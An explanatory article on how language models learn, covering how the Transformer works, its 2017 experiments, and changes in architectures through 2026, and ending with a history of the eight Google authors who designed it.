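# The Transformer's Origins at Google and How RLHF Made Chat Models Usable

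## How do language models learn from text?

Chat models such as ChatGPT depend on two advances. The first is the Transformer, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google published in *Attention Is All You Need* (June 2017). The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a text generator to produce answers that people prefer. Researchers dispute the credit for the Transformer because translation systems already used its main operation, attention, and because eight people signed the paper as equal contributors. They dispute the credit for RLHF because others had trained software on human judgements years before anyone built a chat model that way, and because they disagree about how much RLHF adds to what a model has already learned from text.

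Both advances concern language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a toy model that continues "So long and thanks for" by giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a computer draws one candidate according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot works the same way, with the user's question as the opening and the answer as the continuation.

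### Tokens and vectors

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Some early neural translation systems used only whole words, so they had to leave out rare ones. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) kept the 160,000 most frequent English words and the 80,000 most frequent French ones, and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" marker. When their system translated a sentence about Ulrich Hackenberg, a board member at Audi, the French translation had "Ulrich" followed by the marker instead of his surname.

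Splitting rare words into parts avoids this. The common procedure is byte-pair encoding, described in the University of Washington's *Tokenization* (2026) lecture. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare ones as several. Because English dominates the training text of most models, words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

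A network computes with numbers, so every token in the vocabulary has its own vector (also called an embedding), a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. This helps a model handle sentences that never appeared in its training text. In *A History of Large Language Models*, Gundersen gives the example that if the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are close together, training on "The cat is walking on the sidewalk" also raises the probability of "The dog is walking on the sidewalk".

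### The loss

Next-token prediction needs no hand-made labels, because the text itself supplies the right answers. At each position the model outputs its probabilities, and the training program looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log p$$

The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.386 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605. In the example above, the loss is 0.82 nats if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The formula doesn't include the probabilities of the wrong tokens, but the probabilities must add up to one, so the model can only raise $p$ by lowering the probabilities of other tokens.

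For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the program averages over positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Multiplying the individual token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so a lower average loss means that the model assigns a higher probability to the training text. Papers often report the exponential of this average, called perplexity. An average loss of 1.386 nats gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

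The program then works out whether to raise or lower each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) to reduce the loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this step, called gradient descent, over an enormous amount of text.

This simple objective teaches a model a surprising amount. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences with the last word missing. One stops just before the value of the square root of 4, so predicting the next word takes some arithmetic. Another stops just before the name of the person who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, which requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. In a third example, "The professor said that" is followed by "he". A model trained on enough text like this will associate professors with male pronouns, because learning the regularities in the text lowers the loss, even when those regularities are unwelcome.

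During training, the model always receives the true preceding tokens, even where its own prediction was wrong, a practice known as teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). The inputs for every position are therefore available before the computation starts, so a computer could in principle work on all the positions of a text at once.

### Recurrent networks

The dominant design before 2017 could not take advantage of this. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one token at a time and carries along a state, a vector that it updates at every step. Sutskever and colleagues write the plain version as

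$$h_t = \mathrm{sigm}\left(W^{hx}x_t + W^{hh}h_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current token and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step. The two matrices $W$ hold parameters that stay the same at every step, and sigm maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Another matrix turns $h_t$ into scores for the next token.

The state $h$ has to hold everything the network retains of the earlier text. Wollowski's (2024) lecture slides, *Long-short Term Memory Encoder-Decoder Attention*, use the example "The flights the airline was cancelling were full." To give "were" a higher probability than "was" after "cancelling", the network must keep the plural "flights" in $h$ through a clause about one airline.

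Plain RNNs do this poorly over long distances. Every step transforms the state again, and the correction that comes from the loss has to travel backwards through the same steps, usually shrinking as it goes. The best-known remedy is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It adds gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and that set how much of the old state survives. The principle is easier to see in a simpler relative of the LSTM, the gated unit that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used:

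$$h_t = z_t\circ \tilde{h}_t + (1 - z_t)\circ h_{t-1}$$

The vector $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state, $z_t$ is the gate, and $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Where the gate is close to 0, the old value passes through almost unchanged, and so does the correction passed backward during training.

Gates help a recurrent network carry information across long distances, but the network must still process tokens in order. The state at token 500 depends on the state at token 499, which depends on the one before, and so on to the beginning. A graphics processor (GPU) can do the multiplications within a step in parallel, and it can process several texts together, but it cannot begin step 500 until step 499 is finished. Vaswani and colleagues point out that this is most limiting with long texts, because fewer of them fit into memory at once.

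Recurrence made it harder for Sutskever and colleagues to speed up training. Their LSTM ran at about 1,700 words per second on one GPU, which was too slow for their purposes, so they moved to a machine with eight. Four of the GPUs each ran one layer of the network, and the other four shared the calculation of the word probabilities. They split the work by layer and vocabulary because the recurrence prevented them from splitting it by position in the sentence. Eight GPUs raised the speed to 6,300 words per second, less than four times the speed of one, and training still took about ten days. The Transformer drops the running state and uses self-attention, in which the positions of a text draw information from each other directly.

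### Encoder, decoder and the fixed vector

Much of this work aimed at translation, where a sentence and its translation differ in length and word order, so a network cannot simply output one French word for each English word. In 2014 Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two RNNs together, and Sutskever and colleagues did much the same with LSTMs. The first network, the encoder, reads the source sentence $x$ to its end, and its final state $c$ serves as a summary of the whole. The second, the decoder, writes the translation $y_1,\dots,y_m$ token by token from that summary and from what it has already written:

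$$p(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid c, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is next-token prediction with one extra input, and the same loss trains both networks together.

The fixed size of $c$ is a problem. Sutskever and colleagues used 8,000 numbers whether a sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital." An encoder-decoder with a fixed vector translated the first half correctly but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé" ("based on his state of health"), which leaves out the doctor's job.

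The vector's limited size is probably only part of the explanation. Sutskever and colleagues found that their system translated long sentences well once they fed in the source words in reverse order, which put the first English words close to the first French ones. The vector was no larger than before, so some of the problem seems to come from the difficulty of training across long distances, which reversing the words eased by shortening a few of those distances. Bahdanau and colleagues instead used attention, which gives the decoder access to all of the encoder's states, with weights that change from word to word.

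### Scoring a translation

Translation researchers use a score called BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") to compare their systems. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced it in *BLEU* (2002) as an inexpensive substitute for human judges. It measures how many short sequences of words a machine translation shares with one or more human translations of the same text.

Simple counting would be easy to fool. Take the output "the the the the the the the" and the human version "The cat is on the mat." All seven words occur in the human version, which would make a perfect score. BLEU therefore gives credit for a word only as often as it appears in a single human translation, in this case twice, and the result is 2/7. It computes the same kind of fraction for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four fractions $p_1$ to $p_4$, and multiplies by a brevity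 penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $c$ is the total length of the machine's output and $r$ is the length of the closest-matching human translations. Without the penalty, a system could output only two words that are likely to match, such as "of the", and get a perfect score on the shortest runs.

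Scores go from 0 to 1, though later papers usually multiply by 100 and write 30 for 0.30. Even good translations score far below the maximum. In the original tests, one human translator got 0.3468 when compared with four other human translations and 0.2571 when compared with two, so scores from different test set-ups can't be compared directly. Legitimate rewording also lowers scores, so "East Asian economy" loses points if the human versions all have "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues rely on these errors averaging out over a whole test set, and do not claim that scores for single sentences are reliable.

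### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large, general collection of text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF. This produces a base model, and all the training that follows is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss usually counts only the answer's tokens. Someone has to supply each answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a score for it, so it doesn't need an example answer to copy.

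One of Lambert's prompts, "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence," can illustrate the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. The prompt is the situation, or state, and a complete answer is an action. (One can also treat each token as a separate action and give the score after the last one.) Suppose the model produces two answers. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones, and the other says only that "it's basically just physics". The reward is a number for how good the action was, say 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Training then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the first more probable and answers like the second less probable.

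In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward follows a known rule. In Lambert's example, a thermostat earns a positive reward as long as the room stays near the target temperature. Nobody has such a rule for judging whether an explanation is helpful, so RLHF gets the reward from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons between answers. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum, the check can provide the reward instead of human preferences.

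### Timeline

- **September 2014:** Bahdanau and colleagues add attention to an encoder-decoder for translation.
- **June 2017:** Vaswani and colleagues publish the Transformer.
- **2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train software to play Atari games, and a simulated robot to do a backflip, from people's choices between pairs of video clips.
- **2020:** OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model built on the Transformer.
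- **2022:** OpenAI publishes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and later in the year releases ChatGPT.

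## How does the Transformer work?

The 2017 Transformer is an encoder-decoder for translation, like the recurrent systems before it, but neither half carries a running state. Each half is a stack of six layers. A layer takes in one vector per token and produces a new one for each, and a computer can process all the positions at the same time. Attention first moves information between positions, and then a small network works on each position separately. The vector for "bank" can thus gain information from other words that the sentence is about a river. Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model with 65 million parameters and a big one with 213 million. The sizes below are for the base model.

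### Embeddings and positions

The model looks up an embedding of 512 numbers for each token and multiplies it by $\sqrt{512}$, about 22.6. The encoder, the decoder and the final step that turns the decoder's output into probabilities all share one table of embeddings. For English and German, with a joint vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, the table has about 19 million parameters, so sharing it avoids storing two more tables of that size.

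Attention by itself takes no account of word order. Without some extra signal, "dog" would end up with the same vector in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The model therefore adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position:

$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin\left(pos/10000^{2i/512}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos\left(pos/10000^{2i/512}\right)$$

The index $i$ runs over 256 pairs of entries, and each pair moves around a circle as the position increases, like the tip of a clock hand. The fastest pair is (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. It completes a circle after about 6.3 positions, while the slowest pair takes roughly 60,000.

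Moving $k$ places along the text rotates each sine-cosine pair in the position encoding by an angle that doesn't depend on the starting position. Vaswani and colleagues expected this to make it easy for the model to learn patterns such as "attend to the token three places back". They also thought sinusoids might help with texts longer than those in training, but they didn't report testing this.

### Queries, keys and values

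Attention multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of learned parameters. The results are a query, which represents what the position is looking for, a key, which the queries of other positions can match, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

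$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights for each query are positive and add up to one.

Take $d_k = 4$ and a position with the query (1, 1, 1, 1), in a text of three tokens:

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight |
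|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

The output is the weighted average of the values, $0.665\,(1,0) + 0.245\,(0,1) + 0.090\,(1,1) = (0.755, 0.335)$. It is closest to the first token's value because the first key matched best, but the other two values still contribute. Gradient descent adjusts the three matrices to lower the loss, so the model learns which tokens should match without anyone programming the matches in.

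Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the first weight would be 0.867 instead of 0.665, and longer vectors tend to make the weights even more uneven. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each product $q_i k_i$ has variance 1, and the sum of $d_k$ of them has variance $d_k$. In the real model $d_k$ is 64, so unscaled scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Two keys with scores 8 apart get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. A small change in either score then barely affects the weights, because the slope of a softmax weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1-w)$, which is about 0.0003 here. After scaling, the two scores are 1 apart and the slope is 0.197. During training, the gradients that reach the queries and keys are multiplied by this slope, so the model learns very little from them when the slope is close to zero.

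Vaswani and colleagues say they suspect this. As evidence, they cite an earlier comparison in which unscaled dot products did worse than additive attention when $d_k$ was large. Additive attention, introduced in 2014, scores each match with a small network. They preferred dot products because a GPU can compute them all as one fast matrix multiplication.

### Eight heads

A single attention operation gives each position one weighted average, which can blur things together. A verb may need its subject and also a word that negates it, and a blend of the two is less useful than both. The Transformer therefore runs eight attention operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own matrices:

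$$\text{head}_i = \text{Attention}(QW_i^Q, KW_i^K, VW_i^V), \qquad \text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1,\dots,\text{head}_8)\,W^O$$

In this formula, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stand for the layer's input vectors, and the matrices $W_i$ turn them into queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. Joining the eight heads' outputs end to end gives 512 numbers again, and $W^O$ mixes them. Because each head is an eighth as wide, the eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

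The trained model's attention heads respond to different relationships between words. Vaswani and colleagues show several heads in the fifth encoder layer that connect "making" to the distant words "more difficult", and two that focus sharply when processing "its", apparently linking the pronoun to what it refers to. These examples are hand-picked, and the paper does not measure how much the translations depend on these heads.

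### The feed-forward layer, residual connections and normalisation

After attention, the vector at each position passes through a feed-forward network:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

$W_1$ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_2$ shrinks the result back to 512. Every position uses the same parameters, though each layer has its own. This step holds about 2.1 million of the 3.2 million parameters in an encoder layer, though it gets less notice than attention.

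Attention and the feed-forward network are the layer's two sublayers. The model adds each sublayer's input to its output and normalises the sum:

$$\text{output} = \text{LayerNorm}\left(x + \text{Sublayer}(x)\right)$$

The addition, called a residual connection, means that a sublayer only has to learn a change to the vector. It also lets corrections from the loss bypass the sublayer during training. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a similar range from layer to layer.

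### The decoder and its output

A decoder layer also has self-attention and a feed-forward network, with another attention sublayer between them. In that sublayer, the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's final output, so every word of the translation can draw on every word of the source. This serves the same purpose as the attention that Bahdanau and colleagues added to a recurrent network.

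Teacher forcing gives the decoder the whole correct translation at once, shifted by one place. To keep each position from using the token it has to predict, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If the third token in the worked example came after the query, the weights would be 0.731, 0.269 and 0.

After the last layer, the model multiplies each position's vector by the embedding table to get one score per token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities. In training, one pass through the network produces these probabilities for every position, but the model writes a new translation one token at a time.

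### The price of comparing everything with everything

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with the alternatives for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers:

| Layer type | Operations per layer | Sequential steps | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional, kernel width $k$ | $k n d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ |
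| Self-attention within $r$ neighbours | $r n d$ | constant | $n/r$ |

A convolutional layer computes each position from a window of $k$ neighbours, so connecting distant words takes several layers. With ordinary windows, the number of layers grows as $n/k$. The logarithm in the table applies to windows with gaps that widen from layer to layer. Long paths between distant words were also one of the weaknesses of the recurrent translation systems.

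The $n^2$ arises because each of the $n$ queries is compared with each of the $n$ keys. For a sentence of 50 tokens and $d = 512$, $n^2d$ is about 1.3 million operations, while $nd^2$ is 13 million. The $n^2d$ figure understates the computation in self-attention because it leaves out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which also grow as $nd^2$. On sentences, the main advantage of self-attention was probably its constant number of sequential steps. On long texts, the $n^2$ term dominates. Doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons, and a million tokens require a trillion comparisons per head in every layer, or half that with a mask.

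### The 2017 experiments

Vaswani and colleagues trained Transformers on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs, using one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model took 100,000 steps of 0.4 seconds each, or about 12 hours, and the big model took 300,000 steps over 3.5 days. Each step covered about 25,000 tokens in each language. The learning rate rose for the first 4,000 steps and then fell with the inverse square root of the step number.

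"Attention Is All You Need" compared the Transformer on English-German translation with several other models, including Google's recurrent system GNMT, the convolutional system ConvS2S, and MoE, a recurrent network with extra parts that switch on only for some inputs. The comparison also included ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models.

| System | BLEU | Training cost (operations) |
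|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | $9.6\times10^{18}$ |
| MoE | 26.03 | $2.0\times10^{19}$ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | $1.8\times10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

The base model beat every ensemble, and training it took about a third of the compute used by the least demanding single rival. The big model scored another 1.1 points higher but took as much compute to train as a single GNMT model. These compute figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU.

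For English-French translation, the paper's abstract and results table give the big model's score as 41.8 BLEU, but the running text gives 41.0. Both scores beat the best earlier single model (40.56), but only 41.8 beats the best ensemble (41.29). The base model scored 38.1, below all the competing models listed.

To see whether the design worked outside translation, the researchers also trained a four-layer Transformer to parse English, which means representing a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score that combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the parser finds. With only 40,000 training sentences, the model scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent encoder-decoder and 91.7 for the best parser trained on the same data in the same way. With about 17 million additional sentences,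 mostly parsed by machine, it scored 92.7. Two other systems in the comparison scored higher, at 93.0 and 93.3, but the researchers had done little to tune the Transformer for parsing.

The last set of experiments changed one part of the base model at a time and measured BLEU on a separate English-German set, where the unchanged model scored 25.8. With a single full-width attention head, the model scored 24.9. Sixteen heads did as well as the base model's eight, but thirty-two heads, each only 16 numbers wide, scored 25.4. Shortening the keys to 16 numbers lowered the score by 0.7 points, so Vaswani and colleagues suggested that a more elaborate function than the dot product might match better. Using two layers in each stack instead of six lowered the score to 23.7, while doubling the width of the feed-forward layer raised it to 26.2.

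Training techniques mattered about as much as the number of heads. Dropout sets random entries to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Removing it lowered the score by 1.2 points, to 24.6. Replacing the sinusoids with learned position vectors changed the score from 25.8 to 25.7. Vaswani and colleagues give only one score per variant and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a gap of 0.1 is too small to interpret. They also didn't test removing the $\sqrt{d_k}$ scaling, the residual connections or the normalisation, so these experiments don't show how much the model needs them.

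### What the models of 2025 and 2026 have kept and changed

Developers of the strongest closed models publish little about their designs, so most evidence about current designs comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of these still recognisably follow the 2017 design. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind describes a "decoder-only Transformer", one without the encoder, in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and the Chinese developer DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its models retain the Transformer architecture. These models are far larger than the 2017 original, though. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026).

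**Positions.** The sinusoids have gone, but their frequencies survive. Most models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the token's vector and instead rotates pairs of entries in each query and key. In the version that *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) sets out, the angle for pair $i$ at position $t$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{t}{\theta^{2i/d_k}}$$

With $\theta = 10{,}000$, this is the 2017 formula, applied to each head. Rotating a query and a key by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions.

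Some models now use position encoding only in part of the network. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses rotary position encoding in layers that attend to nearby tokens and none in layers that attend to the whole text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has no position encoding at all. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka writes that he knows of no earlier frontier-level model built that way. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the model gets word order from its recurrent layers, where older information fades.

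**Normalisation and residual connections.** Layer normalisation is commonly replaced by RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. Gemma 4 applies it before and after each sublayer, and also to queries and keys, which keeps attention scores from growing too large, much as dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ does. Residual connections were almost unchanged for years, but several developers altered them in 2026. DeepSeek-V4 carries several parallel copies of the residual vector, and Kimi K3 lets a layer use attention weights to draw on the outputs of earlier layers. According to Raschka, Kimi's version adds about 4% to the training cost for a small but consistent gain. Engineers working on one of Alibaba's Qwen models set the learning rate several times too high to find designs that would stay stable. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026)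 reports that a gated residual connection made training much more stable.

**Feed-forward layers.** Many large models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a mixture of experts, a set of such networks with a small router that picks a few of them for each token. This lets a model store more without a matching rise in computation. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes one that uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, with 16 of its 896 experts active. Other good models, such as Gemma 4 31B, use all their parameters for every token. Inside each network, a gated function called SwiGLU has largely replaced the maximum function used in 2017. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) uses a typical modern layer that combines SwiGLU with RMSNorm, rotary positions, and shared keys and values.

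**Shared keys and values.** To write each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which it keeps in memory in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. Gemma 4 31B has 32 query heads but only 4 key heads in the layers that attend to the whole text. Those layers also reuse keys as values. Because rotary encoding changes only a quarter of each key, the model in principle needs to store 1.25 vectors per token instead of 2, a saving of 37.5%.

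**Fewer comparisons.** Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood for very long texts, and this is now routine. Gemma 4 31B has five layers with a window of 1,024 tokens for every layer that attends to the whole text. Other models choose which tokens to compare. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, has layers in which a learned index selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query (Raschka). DeepSeek combines selection with compression of the cache, and reports that at a million tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor needed. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) brings back a kind of encoder. Its first 20 layers process the text, and the other 20 take their long-range keys and values from the output of those layers. This model's computation per new token rises by only a quarter when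 the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

**Linear attention.** The largest departure from 2017 is the return of a running state. If one leaves out the softmax, the sum over earlier tokens fits into a single matrix $S$, which the model updates at each step and reads with the query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{T} v_t, \qquad \text{output}_t = q_t S_t$$

The matrix stays the same size regardless of the text's length, so computation grows with $n$ rather than $n^2$. This design is close to the fast weight programmers of 1991. As with the fixed-size state of recurrent networks, the drawback is that the model can no longer look up an individual token. Newer versions update the matrix more selectively. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one of these, Kimi Delta Attention, in which the layer retrieves the value already stored for a new key, compares it with the new value and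 writes only the difference, while obsolete information decays. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, it scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics than an older form of linear attention.

Developers usually mix linear layers with ordinary attention. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 that can attend to the whole text. Tan, Shen and colleagues classified 58 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). They found no hybrids among the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026. Their count includes models that mix local and global attention as well as those with linear layers. The sample is hand-picked, and a model's quality depends on much besides its attention, so the trend doesn't prove that hybrids are better. Of the 11 leading open-weight models they examined in September 2026,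 five had linear layers, and all 11 kept some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens.

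## Who designed the Transformer at Google?

The Transformer paper has eight authors. The evidence about what each of them did comes from a footnote in the 2017 paper and from interviews they gave in 2023 and 2024, when the design was famous and seven of them had founded companies. Today in the Markets' *Transformers*, a repost of a 2023 Financial Times feature, draws on interviews with seven of the eight. NVIDIA hosted seven of them on a panel in March 2024, and all eight gave interviews for a longer history published that month. The footnote is only one paragraph long, so most of the detail about how the project went relies on what people remembered six or seven years later.

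### From matching sentences to a design document

By his own account, Jakob Uszkoreit became interested in self-attention around 2014, when he was on a Google team that built systems to answer questions directly on the search page. He thought a network that processed all the words of a passage at once would suit parallel chips better than a recurrent one. Some colleagues were sceptical, as was his father Hans, a well-known computational linguist.

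*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016), with Uszkoreit as the last of its four authors, gives this some support. It presented a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "The man is asleep". Parikh and colleagues argued that a model can often do this by matching small pieces of the two sentences, without building a representation of either sentence as a whole.

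The model works in three steps, called attend, compare and aggregate. In the notation of *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018), slightly simplified, the first step is

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^{T}F(b_j), \qquad (w_{i1},\dots,w_{in}) = \text{softmax}(e_{i1},\dots,e_{in}), \qquad \beta_i = w_{i1}b_1 + \dots + w_{in}b_n$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector of word $i$ in the first sentence, $b_j$ is the vector of word $j$ in the second, and $F$ is a small feed-forward network. $\beta_i$ is an average of the word vectors in the second sentence, with more weight on those that better match word $i$. The same calculation in the other direction gives each word in the second sentence an average from the first. A second small network then compares each word with its average. The model adds up the comparisons for each sentence and uses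 the two totals to classify the pair.

The first step is already close to the Transformer's attention. $F(a_i)$ acts as a query, $F(b_j)$ as a key, and $b_j$ as a value. The step also saves computation, because $F$ runs once per word rather than once per pair of words. For sentences of 14 and 8 words, that means 22 runs instead of 112. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes this as linear rather than quadratic complexity, though the model still computes 112 dot products.

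The model achieved the best results at the time on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, a standard collection of sentence pairs, with almost ten times fewer parameters than earlier systems. It used no information about word order, which suggested that recurrence mattered less for this task than most researchers assumed.

The paper is weaker evidence for self-attention. The model's main attention operation runs between two sentences. Parikh and colleagues took attention within a sentence from other researchers' work and added it as an option, which improved the results further. The model also only sorts sentence pairs into categories and can't translate. Still, Vaswani and colleagues later cited the paper as one of the few cases of attention being used without a recurrent network.

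Uszkoreit remembers wanting to try the approach on longer texts and bigger tasks, while his three co-authors preferred to use what they had in Google's search and advertising products. None of the three co-wrote the Transformer paper.

Uszkoreit found new collaborators in 2016. Over lunch, Illia Polosukhin complained that his question-answering team needed a model that could respond within milliseconds, and Uszkoreit suggested self-attention. Ashish Vaswani, who worked in the next building at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, heard about the idea and joined them. The three wrote a design document called "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks", which opened with "We are awesome" and ended with a cartoon of six robots from the Transformers toy series. Uszkoreit says they used the name from the first day because the mechanism would transform the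 information it took in, and because he had owned two of the toys as a child.

The words "Various Tasks" in the document's title suggest that the three had more than translation in mind. Aidan Gomez likewise said on NVIDIA's panel that the ambition to handle every type of data was there on "day zero". But Gomez joined after the document was written, so the title is better evidence than his recollection.

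### The plateau and the rewrite

Niki Parmar, a recent graduate on Uszkoreit's team, began testing variants of the model. Llion Jones, who reported to Polosukhin, heard about self-attention from a colleague outside the group and joined too. Polosukhin left Google in early 2017 to start a company.

Łukasz Kaiser and his intern Gomez, then an undergraduate, had a separate project at Google Brain. Kaiser had been working on reducing sequential computation for some time, and "Attention Is All You Need" cites his Extended Neural GPU, a convolutional model from 2016, as an earlier attempt. Gomez recalls a deliberate discussion about whether to merge the two projects. The Financial Times feature describes three groups that had each worked on some aspect of self-attention before they combined.

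The team tried the model on translation. According to Uszkoreit, it did about as well as the best alternatives to LSTMs, but no better than LSTMs themselves. Then Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard a conversation about the project and offered to help.

Accounts differ about the conversation Shazeer overheard. Shazeer remembers walking past Kaiser's workspace while Vaswani talked about self-attention and Parmar listened with enthusiasm. In the version that Today in the Markets reposts, he overheard Vaswani and Uszkoreit in a hallway in early 2017. Who was there probably doesn't matter much, but the accounts also place the conversation at different points in the project. In the 2023 feature, the chance meeting turned some promising prototypes into a formal collaboration. In the 2024 interviews, Shazeer arrived after the others had already joined forces and got stuck,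 which makes his contribution look much more decisive.

Shazeer wrote his own implementation. "I took the basic idea and made the thing up myself," he said in 2024, adding that he occasionally asked Kaiser questions. The results improved sharply. Uszkoreit attributes much of the improvement to skill in making a model run well on hardware, which he calls "a giant bag of black magic tricks" that very few people have mastered.

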